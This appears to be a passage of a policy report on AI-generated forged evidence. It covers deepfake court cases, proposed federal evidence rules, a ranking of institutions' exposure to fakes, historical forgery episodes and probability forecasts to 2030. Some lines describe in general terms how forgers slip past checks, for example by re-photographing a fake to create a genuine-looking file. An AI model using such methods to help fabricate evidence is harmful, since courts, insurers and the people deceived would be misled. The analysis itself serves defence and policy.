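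One witness is often enough to meet the lower standard. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 dispute in Virginia over a settlement, one side offered a recording of a phone call and the other called it a deepfake. After a hearing, the judge accepted the recording because a person who knew the defendant's voice had vouched for it. The case appears in the *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026), a collection of papers for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules.

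Recognizing a voice is weak evidence that a recording is genuine. If an acquaintance would recognize the voice in a genuine recording 95% of the time and in a clone 80% of the time, the rate for clones in experiments by Barrington and colleagues, her recognition multiplies the odds that the recording is genuine by only about 1.2. Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who drafts the committee's proposals as its reporter, commented that deepfakes can fool the very people who know someone's voice.

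### Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

A California judge rejected an AI-generated video of a witness in a housing dispute in Alameda County. Ariel and Maridol Mendones had sued without a lawyer and wanted the judge to rule for them without a trial, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. Two of their exhibits appeared to show a witness named Geri Haas talking to a camera.

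Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the speaker was monotone, did not pause where a person normally would and moved her mouth out of time with the words. When the judge compared the video with genuine footage of Haas in another exhibit, the accent, pace and gestures did not match. The file's metadata, the hidden data about how a device made it, also suggested that the video was fake. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes her finding that the metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus, while the plaintiffs' explanation of the video depended on Apple features that require an iPhone 15 Pro. She also found that a picture from a doorbell camera showed a man in color against a black-and-white background.

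In July 2025 the judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain the exhibits under oath, and in September she dismissed the whole case. According to PilieroMazza's *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Interference*, she thought a fine too light and a referral for prosecution too severe. TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* reports that in November she refused to reconsider.

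The outcome is less reassuring than it sounds because the video was, in Capra's words, "one of the worst deepfakes ever", and the judge happened to have real footage of the same woman. The judge wrote that she was still suspicious of other exhibits but lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them.

The threat of dismissal also deters mainly litigants with good cases. Suppose a litigant has a 50% chance of winning honestly, an 80% chance with an undetected fake, and no chance if someone exposes it. Forging improves the litigant's chances only if the risk of exposure is below about 38%. For a litigant with a 10% chance without the fake and a 60% chance with an undetected one, forging helps until the risk of exposure reaches about 83%.

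### How often judges see it

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial and bankruptcy judges about deepfake challenges. Of the 931 who replied (a 45% response rate), 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. Ten had seen one challenge, one had seen two and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28 in two years. Most arose in civil cases.

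Five of the 15 judges who had faced such a challenge wanted a new rule, compared with 55% of those who had not. Fifteen judges are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the view that the existing tools mostly work when somebody objects.

The survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged, but one judge described such a case. An informant in Texas gave the government false audiovisual evidence, and prosecutors obtained an indictment against an innocent person. They later dropped the case without explanation. The truth came out in open court only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established whether AI produced the material.

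State courts, which the survey left out, may see more of this. Brinsa cites a Virginia judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images. Judge Erica Yew of California told NBC News that she thinks AI-made evidence is much more common than publicly reported, and that she knew of no central place where courts could record it.

Unfounded accusations of forgery also take up courts' time. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man suing a Las Vegas casino claimed that someone had used AI to insert words he never said into security footage. His evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the picture. The police and the casino's owner each had to file a sworn declaration or expert report, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim.

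### The proposed federal rules

The committee has been working on two proposals. One, Draft Rule 707, concerns machine output that does the work of an expert, such as a program's estimate of how a crash happened. A party offering such output without an expert witness would have to show that it meets the reliability standard for expert testimony. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, the committee discussed its growing concerns in May, and its parent body, the Standing Committee, sent the draft back for more study in June.

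The Justice Department, one of the critics, argued that data from hospitals' heart monitors and cars' crash recorders reach juries through records clerks and doctors who cannot explain how the devices work, and that a new rule might oblige parties to find someone who can. It also complained that a crime laboratory might have to defend the same instrument in case after case, and that a single loss would count against it in every other case. But the Horizon convictions show what can happen when a prosecutor uses the same system hundreds of times and courts do not test it.

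Draft Rule 901(c) would require a party claiming that generative AI fabricated an item to first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, and one witness who recognizes the voice on a recording would ordinarily not be enough. The draft also covers the sealed public documents that now need no further proof of authenticity.

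Supporters of a common threshold can point to courts that have handled deepfake claims differently. An Iowa appeals court gave no weight to a defendant's unsupported claim that a video of him abusing someone was fake. A federal judge in California told a defendant who doubted some wiretap recordings that he could make his argument to the jury, although he had shown no grounds for it. New York's highest court, in Capra's reading, seems to expect the party offering a video to show that it is not a deepfake, even when the other side has given no reason for suspicion. A common threshold would stop litigants from gaining anything by merely claiming that evidence is a deepfake.

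A September 2026 version of the draft came with a list of facts that could justify a challenge, such as missing metadata, gaps in the chain of custody and the absence of the original file. Brinsa notes that at most two of the eight items concern what a person can see or hear, which is sensible because people are bad at spotting fakes by eye. But the draft covers only generative AI, so a party who can show that a video is false, but not how it was made, may get no help. The Pelosi video, which was only slowed down, would fall outside it. Capra accepted this possible gap because standard tools detect older kinds of fakery more easily.

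On October 15, 2026, Shira Anderson of OpenAI told the committee in Boston that she did not believe any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in the future, and Devin Norder of Meta said that people could no longer tell new synthetic media from real media. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) led with these warnings. Both speakers work on labels and watermarks, and Brinsa treats their view as an honest forecast from people in a position to know. But it is still a forecast, and one commercial detector did well on the fake documents in the test by Yang and colleagues.

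Neither draft is in force in December 2026. In May the committee put off both questions, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), and its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, said getting the deepfake rule right was worth a year's delay. LCJ, a group of corporate defense lawyers, describes the October event in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* as a chance to ask whether either rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. If the committee had published Rule 901(c) for comment in the spring of 2026, the earliest the rule could have taken effect was December 2028, and a year's delay moves that to December 2029.

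### Whether courts need new rules at all

Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) argue in *Deepest Fakes*, a George Washington Law Review article, that courts can cope without much change. They start from the worst case, in which fakes cost nothing and no test can tell them from genuine recordings. They compare this with the early twentieth century, when courts had to deal with witnesses who could lie and with paintings and photographs that were easy to falsify. Those courts let the parties probe each item and gave jurors the surrounding facts. Diamantis and colleagues expect today's courts to do the same, with small procedural changes, while jurors learn to stop trusting recordings automatically.

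The evidence scholar Ed Cheng makes a similar case in an essay that Capra discusses. Recordings earned special trust because they were hard to forge. If forging becomes easy, jurors will assume that fewer recordings are genuine, and will believe a video only as much as they believe whoever presents it. Cheng adds that courts have no special rules for eyewitnesses, although people overrate their testimony.

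Capra replied that jurors could be wrong for a long time before they adjust, and that even then their lower general trust would apply equally to genuine and fake videos. The warehouse formula supports the second point, since a higher f lowers the editor's credence in a real photograph as much as in a fake one. In court, this harms the honest party with good evidence. Cheng's comparison with eyewitnesses is not very comforting either, because it took decades of experiments and publicity to change their reputation.

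According to Legal Theory Blog, Wang, Cerrone and Sevier recently asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. The participants did slightly worse than chance. They tended to accept synthetic images and audio as real, and to dismiss genuine video and text as fake. Legal training did not help, and people were most confident about the kind of item they judged worst.

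But the participants judged the items without the context that the adversarial process is meant to supply, such as who made the recording, where the original is and what other witnesses saw. The study therefore shows that jurors need that context, but not whether they use it well. The score also depends a lot on which fakes the researchers chose, because there were only 28 items. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier want judges to apply the more-likely-than-not test whenever an opponent gives a specific reason to suspect AI. Rule 901(c) is harder to trigger because it requires evidence from which a reasonable person could conclude that the item is a fabrication.

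An opponent with time and money can get the best context by having an expert examine the device that supposedly made the recording. In a Forbes article excerpted in the committee's papers, the forensic examiner Lars Daniel describes comparing a photograph with the thousands of others on a phone, using their sequential file names, timestamps and records of which app created them. A forged screenshot of a threatening message will usually have no matching entry in the phone's message database. A forger could get a genuine file by using the phone to photograph the fake on a screen, though Daniel says an experienced examiner can often spot the traces.

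All these arguments, for and against new rules, depend on someone objecting to the evidence, and in some proceedings nobody does. A person asking for an emergency protective order may appear before a judge without the other party present, and the judge may have to decide the same day. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, imagined his wife cloning his voice to fake a threatening message and taking it to a courthouse to get a restraining order. He said judges "will sign every single time". A grand jury deciding whether to indict also normally hears only the prosecution's side, and the Texas fabrication got through at that stage.

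Rule 901(c) would not help in these hearings, because an opponent has to invoke it. Judges can do more by asking questions themselves, without waiting for an objection. A guide from the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute suggests asking where an item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what other evidence supports it. The last question matters most, because the person seeking an urgent order could answer the first three falsely.

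### Insurers and lenders

Many small insurance claims have even less protection than an emergency hearing, because the claimant does not have to face anybody. A driver just photographs a dent and uploads the picture. Suppose the claim is for $600 and sending an adjuster to look at the car costs $100. If visits always expose false claims, they pay for themselves only when more than one claim in six is false. Below that rate, the insurer saves money by tolerating the fraud.

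Examining the picture more closely is cheaper but unreliable, since lay people in the SLED-1400 test accepted about a third of the fakes. Daniel's article mentions AI-generated damage photographs that passed an insurer's initial review, and an entirely fabricated video of a medical appointment used to support a disability claim.

Daniel also gives two much-quoted figures. The British loss adjuster McLarens reported a 300% rise in suspected fake documents in the first quarter of 2023, and Allianz warned of a threefold jump in manipulated images, video and documents. Daniel does not give the starting number for either. Image generators in early 2023 were poor at editing a real photograph of a bumper, so ordinary editing software probably accounts for most of the rise. The figures show that claimants were already altering evidence before AI made it much easier.

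Lenders have more to lose on each forgery than insurers do, as the suspect home loans at Commonwealth Bank showed. They can also protect themselves more easily, because they can check a salary or a bank balance with whoever issued the record, while an insurer has no such source for a dent in a car. Lenders that get their data directly from the bank and the tax office are much less exposed than those that still accept PDFs from customers.

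### Welfare and asylum offices

Welfare offices pay each claimant a small sum, so forgers gain most by making many claims. In England, five members of a gang obtained about £54 million in Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, between 2016 and 2021. They supported thousands of false claims with invented tenancy agreements, counterfeit payslips and forged letters from landlords, employers and doctors. Most of this happened before AI could generate documents, and writing the letters must have been much of the work. The benefits department could check wages against tax records, but England had no register of private tenancies to check the agreements against.

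An asylum claim matters far more to the person making it, and the office can't ask the persecuting government to confirm an arrest warrant. But asylum officers have never relied much on documents. The UN refugee agency tells them in its handbook that applicants who can prove everything they say will be the exception, so g in the formula is low. If only one genuine refugee in ten can bring a supporting paper, arriving without one should multiply the odds that the story is true by 0.9, a small change.

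Asylum offices are more likely to go wrong by rejecting genuine documents. In *Singh and Others v. Belgium* (2012), a family from Afghanistan's Sikh minority submitted emails with certificates from the UN refugee agency in New Delhi, showing that the agency had registered them as refugees. A Belgian appeals board gave the papers no weight because such documents were easy to forge. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Belgium because the authorities could simply have asked the agency. AI forgery makes it more tempting to dismiss documents as the board did, so it is more important for authorities to check with the issuer.

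### Newsrooms and human-rights investigators

Reporters covering breaking news have the least time to check evidence. On May 22, 2023, an apparently AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread from verified Twitter accounts to several broadcasters abroad, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, dipped for a few minutes. Within about half an hour, the local fire department denied that there had been an explosion. That was quick by most standards, but a trader who knew the picture was coming would have had time to profit.

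Satellite images help newsrooms most when reporters cannot reach a place or when a government disputes their findings. After Russian troops left the Ukrainian town of Bucha at the end of March 2022, Russia's defense ministry said that the bodies in its streets had appeared only afterwards. The New York Times compared video of the street with images Maxar had taken throughout the occupation. Dark shapes the size of bodies were already in the same places by March 11.

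That check worked because the company had stored its images before anyone knew what would be disputed. Pictures that appear on social media during a dispute lack that protection, as the fakes of the Iran war showed, and newsrooms can't run the check when operators withhold images. Human-rights investigators use the same archives but can spend months on a case, interviewing survivors and waiting for restricted images to be released. They also expect the accused government to attack every piece of evidence. A fake is therefore less likely to survive in a human-rights report than in the first hour of news coverage.

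### Arms-control verifiers

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, buys commercial satellite images and uses them to decide what its inspectors should ask to see. It has relied on them more since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and Iran kept inspectors away from the damaged plants. Images are a poor substitute for a visit because they can show trucks at a tunnel entrance but not what the trucks carry. The agency gets its images from suppliers, so to mislead it with a fake image, a forger would have to get the fake into a satellite operator's system. A shortage of images is probably a greater danger to the agency than forgery.

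Documents from other governments are harder to trace. In early 2003 the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Agency staff found within weeks that the letters were forged. One, dated October 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported the forgery to the UN Security Council on March 7, and the invasion of Iraq began less than two weeks later.

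A forger using a language model with web search would probably have named the right minister. The agency could still have asked Niger's mining companies where their uranium had gone, which is a stronger but slower test. Governments that want to act quickly can do so before the companies answer.

### Auditors and scientific journals

Auditors know that clients can forge bank statements, so auditing standards treat a balance that comes directly from the bank as better evidence than one the client provides. This safeguard fails if the client can pose as the bank. Russell Wasendorf, who ran the Iowa futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, stole more than $200 million from customers over nearly 20 years. He forged bank statements with a scanner, a printer and image-editing software, and gave the auditor a post office box that he controlled as the bank's address. His scheme collapsed in July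 2012, when the industry's regulator began to get balances from banks electronically.

A better forgery would not have saved him, and AI would not help a later forger much unless he could also fake the electronic reply. Auditors are more exposed on invoices and contracts, because these come from many small companies that auditors have no routine way of contacting.

Scientific journals have no independent record against which to check an image. In many fields a photograph of cells or of a protein test is the result, and only the researchers hold the raw files. In 2016 Elisabeth Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang reported that 3.8% of the 20,621 biomedical papers they had checked by eye contained inappropriately duplicated images. At least half of those papers showed signs of deliberate manipulation. Their method worked because faking a figure used to require a real image to copy. Someone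 who generates a new picture for every figure leaves no duplicate to find, and people with relevant experience did only moderately well at telling generated tissue images from real ones.

Reviewers can also miss obvious errors. In February 2024 the journal *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a paper with AI-generated illustrations, including one of a rat with impossibly large genitals and nonsense labels. The authors had disclosed using the image generator Midjourney. Readers ridiculed the pictures, and the journal retracted the paper within days. The pictures were diagrams, not data, so the case is better evidence of how closely reviewers look than of how good the fakes were. Journals could ask for the instrument's original files for each figure, though a determined cheat may learn to generate those too.

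### The ranking

The table gives each institution a score from 0 (little exposure) to 2 (high exposure) on each of the five criteria. "Checking" is high where staff have no practical way to consult an independent record, and "no opponent" is high where nobody outside the institution is likely to dispute an item before the institution decides. Courts and news work appear twice because their exposure depends heavily on the setting. Where totals tie, the institution with more documented forgery comes first. The scores are judgments of how easily a fake can change a decision, not of how much harm it does.

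| Rank | Institution | Reliance | Checking | Gain | Speed | No opponent | Total | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lenders | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | Many still accept customers' copies for large loans |
| 2 | Insurers, small claims | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Visits cost too much, so the photograph decides |
| 3 | Courts, urgent or one-sided hearings | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | The judge decides before the other side speaks |
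| 4 | Scientific journals | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 | Only the authors hold the raw images |
| 5 | Newsrooms, breaking news | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Checks exist but take longer than the deadline |
| 6 | Welfare offices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Tax data cover wages but not tenancies |
| 7 | Asylum offices | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | They cannot ask the issuer, but rely mainly on interviews |
| 8 | Auditors | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | Banks confirm balances directly |
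| 9 | Courts, contested trials | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | An opponent can demand the device and the original file |
| 10 | Human-rights investigators | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | They have time, and accused governments contest everything |
| 11 | Arms-control verifiers | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | They use their own sensors, inspectors and image suppliers |

No other institution overtakes the top three when the weight of any one criterion is doubled, although journals and breaking news sometimes tie with them. The order could change if institutions change how they work. For example, a lender that stopped accepting customers' copies would score 0 for checking and at most 1 for reliance, which would tie it with the welfare offices.

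## Forecasts for each kind of evidence

Lenders top the ranking because many still accept customers' copies of documents. How long they continue to do so will matter about as much as how good the forgeries get. Forgery has become cheap several times before, and those cases give some idea of how long people keep relying on appearance, what they turn to afterwards and who bears the losses in the meantime.

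### Banknotes, ghosts and photocopiers

In February 1797 the Bank of England, short of gold, stopped exchanging its notes for it, and soon issued £1 and £2 notes to replace coins. Crosby, in *The Bank Restriction Act (1797) and Banknote Forgery*, describes these notes as hastily and very poorly produced. They went to working people who were new to paper money. Within weeks, huge numbers of forgeries were coming back to the Bank's cashiers, according to the London Record Society's *Prisoners' Letters to the Bank of England, 1781-1827* (2007). At one trial, even the Bank's own engraver admitted that he could swear a £2 note was forged only by relying on a single mark, which the Bank changed every month.

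People had no good alternative, so they kept using these notes for 24 years. The Bank had little reason to hurry, because it refused to pay out on forgeries and the last holder bore the loss. It prosecuted more than 2,000 people, many of them poor people who had passed notes made by others. More than 300 people were hanged, according to the Bank of England's *Freshfields Prison Correspondence 1781-1840*. In April 1818, General Thornton told Parliament he had heard that the Bank had rejected a harder-to-forge design because of the expense, and argued that the prosecutions probably cost as much (Hansard). Crosby explains that inflation and war debt, not the public outcry, brought back payment in gold in 1821.

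Photographs took longer. In 1869 New York's city marshal charged William Mumler with fraud for selling portraits of people with the ghosts of their dead relatives. Skeptics had followed him into the darkroom without working out his method, Smithsonian Magazine reports, and the judge dismissed the case for lack of proof. That May the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Faking remained common for decades. Filmmakers used toy boats to stage naval battles of the Spanish-American War in 1898, and in 1902 a speaker told the Photographers' Association of America that he admired "legitimate faking". Manipulation became less common only around the 1930s, when news photographers' reputations had come to depend on avoiding it. By then, about sixty years after the Mumler case, readers trusted the newspaper that printed a picture. In the meantime, bereaved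 customers and the people in the pictures, who had no power over the photographers, bore the losses.

Color copiers brought a faster response. In 1985 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, warned that high-quality copiers and scanners would spread within five years and threaten the dollar. An appendix to the council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) repeats the warning, which had proved right by then. The council estimated that copiers produced $1 million in fake notes in 1990 and $6 million to $8 million in 1992. Amateurs had begun counterfeiting too. Of 115 cases involving $20 notes made on ink-jet machines, 23 involved a single note.

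The Treasury began issuing redesigned notes in 1996, with features that copiers could not reproduce. By 2005 about half of the counterfeits found in the United States were made with digital equipment, up from less than 1% in 1995, but counterfeits overall became rarer. Judson (2025), in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, finds that at most one in 40,000 notes was counterfeit in 2023, compared with one in 10,000 in the 2005 data. The public still bears the loss, about 30 cents per resident a year. Cashiers can still judge a note by its look and feel because the Treasury redesigned the notes.

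That remedy could not work for checks, because anyone with a desktop computer could print a convincing one. The Los Angeles Times' *Amount of Check Fraud Rose Substantially in ’93* (1994) reported that bad checks rose from 536,000 in 1991 to 1.3 million in 1993, and banks' losses from $247 million to $815 million. But the survey's average of $1,058 per bad check in 1991 implies losses of about $570 million that year, so losses may have risen much less than reported.

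Banks bore these losses, and within about a decade they had contained them. Attempted check fraud rose from $4.3 billion in 2001 to $5.5 billion in 2003, but losses fell from $698 million to $677 million, according to *Attempted check fraud increase to $5.5 Billion according to ABA survey*, a release from the American Bankers Association. Counterfeit checks made up only 15% of the losses. One of the banks' best tools was "positive pay", in which a company sends its bank the numbers of the checks it has issued and the bank compares them with those that arrive, so the bank relies on the company's records rather than the check's appearance.

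These cases suggest that the speed of change depends mainly on whether the party that decides to accept an item also pays for its mistakes. Banks that bore the losses on bad checks adapted in about ten years. The Bank of England left the public to bear the losses on forged notes, and it went 24 years without replacing its notes with better ones.

### How the deepfake forecasts of 2018 to 2021 turned out

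Alarmed forecasters were usually too early. In October 2019 Hao Li, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, said that perfect deepfake videos could arrive in six to twelve months, down from his earlier estimate of two to three years. Public Radio East's *Perfect Deepfake Tech Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected* (2019) reports that by "perfect" he meant that even the best possible algorithm could not tell them from real video. In 2025, about five years after the date Li predicted, ordinary viewers could barely tell Veo 3's silent clips from real ones. Software still catches many fakes in late 2026, so deepfakes do not yet meet Li's definition.

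Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet in June 2018 that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere before the end of that year. The video had to get more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it, according to Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018). No such video from 2018 is known, so she seems to have lost. The threshold was high compared with the fewer than 1 million views that the Tehran Times' post of the altered radar picture drew in 2026.

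The skeptics did better on politics. In Axios' *Why the deepfakes threat is shallow* (2019), the disinformation researcher Darren Linvill expected deepfakes to be "less of a problem than funny memes". Camille François of the research firm Graphika said that well-funded propagandists reused existing content because faking it was inefficient. Old or out-of-context footage still outnumbered AI fakes by about two to one among the fact-checked claims from May 2026. But François's reason no longer holds, since making a fake now takes one typed sentence.

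Undark's *How Worried Should We Be About Deepfakes* (2018) suggested that deepfakes might never be a significant threat. The theft of about €95 million from Fideuram with the help of a cloned voice refutes that. Undark was right that investigators could still find witnesses and weigh other evidence. Its argument that news coverage would put the public on its guard was only half right, because in later experiments warnings made people more suspicious of genuine items as well as fake ones.

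Keir Giles, a Russia specialist, similarly argued that deepfakes would fool nobody because everyone expected them, and called them the "dog that never barked". But according to a reply published by Stanford CIS, a law school research center, deepfakes were already doing harm, mostly in ways the public never saw.

The most detailed forecast was Tim Hwang's *Deepfakes – Primer and Forecast* (2020), written for a NATO-accredited research center in Riga.

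| Hwang's forecast, May 2020 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Easy tools for making deepfakes will reach the public | Right |
| Slowed-down clips and false captions will go on working | Right |
| Widely used tools will be the easiest to detect, because detectors can learn from many samples | Mostly wrong. General AI models caught 6% of pictures from one of Google's generators, though watermarks expose some |
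| The main threat will come from rich, organized groups with their own models | Wrong so far. Most of the known forgers used public tools |
| People who appear in little footage will be hard to imitate | Wrong. Five minutes of speech got a reporter past his bank's voice check in 2023 |
| Detection and forgery will reach a stalemate | Mixed. Voice detectors held level from 2021 to 2026, while older photograph detectors failed |

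In 2019, philosophers made forecasts about evidence in general. Don Fallis told Axios that once deepfakes were cheap, videos and photographs would be "no more probative, than a drawing". That is now nearly true of a silent clip from an unknown account, but not of footage if an editor can phone the person who filmed it. Rini saw no further "ledge" to catch people once they could no longer trust video. Several other kinds of evidence have since filled that role, including satellite archives, banks' own records and signatures made inside cameras. Axios also suggested that 3D video might become the new backstop, and Sony's signing cameras now record whether the subject had depth.

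Some slightly later forecasts have also held up poorly. RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023) argued that people were "remarkably skilled" at spotting fakes, because participants in a test rated a convincing video of Vladimir Putin 70% likely to be fake when the best software rated it 8% likely. By 2026 lay people were right about photographs of damaged goods only 65% of the time. Europol warned in 2022 that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026, according to Harrison's *Experts*. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) cites a count by the firm Graphite that AI writes roughly as many online articles as people do. Articles are only part of online content, but a share near half does not support Europol's forecast.

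Forecasters generally overestimated the effect of AI forgery on elections and underestimated its effect on fraud. They also predicted technically perfect forgeries too early and easy-to-use tools too late. The forecasts below therefore focus on financial fraud and the courts, and assume that institutions will change more slowly than AI generation tools.

### Forgery rates to 2030

All probabilities and forgery rates from here on are this report's own estimates as of December 2026, with published forecasts beside them where they exist. Nobody has measured the forgery rate f for contested cases, where someone stands to gain from a false record and another party disputes it. The rates in the table are therefore judgments, informed by the fact-checkers' counts, the fraud figures and the cost of making each fake.

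The likelihood ratio is g/f + (1 − g), as in the warehouse example. The table assumes that g, the chance that a genuine record exists and reaches the person deciding, is 0.5 for photographs and satellite images and 0.9 for logs and documents. For signed photographs, it assumes that g rises from 0.1 in 2026 to 0.25 in 2030 as more phones sign their photographs. When a record comes from an independent holder, f also includes insider fraud and honest error.

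| Item | False records, late 2026 | Likelihood ratio | False records, 2030 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph or video from an unknown source | 5% | 10.5 | 15% | 3.8 |
| Photograph with a trusted signature | 0.1% | 100 | 0.3% | 84 |
| Screenshot of a satellite image | 8% | 6.8 | 15% | 3.8 |
| Satellite image from the operator's archive | 0.1% | 500 | 0.1% | 500 |
| Log supplied by an interested party | 4% | 23 | 10% | 9.1 |
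| Log from a holder with no stake | 0.5% | 180 | 0.5% | 180 |
| Copy of a document supplied by an interested party | 10% | 9.1 | 25% | 3.7 |
| Document confirmed by its issuer | 0.3% | 300 | 0.3% | 300 |

Any of these rates could be three times too high or too low. If the true figure for photographs in 2030 is 5%, the ratio stays at 10.5, and an editor who starts at 20% credence would reach 72%. If it is 45%, the ratio falls to 1.6, and the same editor would reach 29%. The gap between an unsupported item and the same kind of record from an independent holder is much larger than this uncertainty, except for logs, where the gap is only about twentyfold by 2030.

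### Photographs and video

| Statement | Check at end of | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A study of at least 500 lay people, using only generators released after 2026, finds them right less than 60% of the time about still photographs | 2028 | 80% |
| An independent test finds a commercial detector that catches more than half of the newest generators' pictures and flags under 2% of real ones | 2028 | 70% |
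| Apple signs ordinary photographs by default on at least one iPhone model | 2028 | 35% |
| At least five of the ten largest US car insurers accept claim photographs only if the customer takes them live in the insurer's app | 2030 | 35% |
| A US federal rule of evidence with a special test for suspected deepfakes is in force | 2030 | 20% |

The first estimate is high because lay people are already close to that level. Participants in the SLED-1400 test would have been right about 59% of the time without the two weakest generators. If the forecast is wrong, it will most likely be because nobody runs such a study or because the researchers choose easy subjects.

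In 2026 Hive's detector caught 75% of the fakes from OpenAI's newest generator with under 1% false alarms, and a vendor needs only a few thousand samples of a new generator's output to retrain. Hwang's argument about samples may therefore hold for companies that keep retraining, even though it failed for detectors that researchers left unchanged. Shira Anderson of OpenAI expects that no scientific method will be able to detect AI images in the future, which conflicts with the detector forecast, but she may be right eventually.

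Apple's current signing mode is optional and produces plain-looking pictures, while most customers prefer processed ones. Google already signs photos by default on the Pixel 10, which puts some pressure on Apple. The federal rule is less likely. For it to be in force by December 2030, a draft would have to go out for public comment by about the summer of 2028, and in 2026 officials were talking of shelving the project.

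Institutions will stop accepting unverified pictures and recordings at different times. Careful newsrooms already refuse to rely on an unknown account's picture of a disputed event, and by 2028 nearly all large newsrooms probably will. Insurers are likely to follow around 2030 for small claims, by requiring customers to take photographs live in an app. Courts will still admit ordinary recordings in 2030 if one witness vouches for them, so the change there will be in how much weight jurors and judges give them. There is about a 2% chance that the Associated Press, Reuters or AFP will refuse all unsigned eyewitness pictures by the end of 2028, because they would lose most of the pictures that bystanders send.

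Cheaper single pictures would hardly change these estimates, since a picture already costs very little. Cheaper video would matter more if it stayed consistent for several minutes and had sound, and so would a tool that turns one request into photographs, a video and a matching phone log. If such a tool became popular, the 2030 forgery rate might be nearer 25%, which would lower the ratio to 2.5. Free models as good as the commercial ones would have a similar effect, because nobody could ensure that their output carried a watermark. If the main social media platforms began to keep and display credentials, Apple would have more reason to sign by default, and the estimate for Apple doing so should rise to about 55%.

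### Satellite images

| Statement | Check at end of | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor attach a signature that anyone can check to the images they sell | 2028 | 30% |
| The Associated Press, Reuters, AFP or the BBC presents an AI-made or AI-altered satellite image as genuine and later corrects it | 2028 | 35% |
| At some point in 2028, a US operator withholds or delays images of a conflict at the US government's request | 2028 | 75% |
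| Someone shows that a forger placed a fake image in a commercial operator's own archive | 2030 | 4% |

Signing images would cost operators little and would help editors. But most paying customers are governments and companies that download images directly and don't need a signature. Operators also crop, sharpen and color images for different buyers, so they would have to sign each version.

The chance that one of the big news agencies is fooled by a fake image is well below half, because they have staff who know how to check images against an archive. Wars raise the chance because they produce many pictures in a few hours and because operators may be withholding images that would expose a fake. Operators withheld images at the government's request twice in 2026, in the spring and again by November, with little resistance. At least one conflict involving American forces seems likely in 2028,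 although a court challenge or a change of policy could end the requests.

Jake Godin of Bellingcat has predicted more fake satellite images and more false claims that real ones are fake. The rates in the table are consistent with the first prediction. By the end of 2028, large newsrooms will probably stop accepting satellite screenshots that lack a catalog number, though social media users will keep sharing them. Newsrooms will instead ask for a link to the operator's own record of the image or a matching image from another country's satellite.

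If two operators did start signing images, the forecast for screenshots should become more pessimistic. If four in five genuine images in circulation carried a signature by 2030, for example, an unsigned screenshot would have a ratio of only about 1.2. The return of a tool like Google Earth's image feature would raise the forgery rate. Reliable high-resolution images from operators outside the United States would reduce the harm from withholding, even if American companies continued to withhold theirs.

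### Sensor logs

| Statement | Check at end of | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A court in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia finds in a published decision that a party used AI to fabricate a phone, vehicle, wearable or server log | 2028 | 50% |
| Researchers publish a test of whether professional investigators can tell fabricated logs of these kinds from real ones | 2028 | 65% |
| Criminal courts in England and Wales no longer presume that a computer was working properly, at least for evidence that software generates | 2030 | 45% |

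Logs are easy to fabricate and dull to read, so some litigants will already have tried using fake ones. The 50% forecast is lower than the chance that a litigant uses AI to forge a log, because a judge must also notice the forgery and write a decision saying that the forger used AI. In many cases the judge will find only that the log is false. If the missing test does appear, there is about a 75% chance that investigators who see only the file will be right less than two thirds of the time. By 2024, time-series generators had reduced a simple classifier's accuracy to close to that level.

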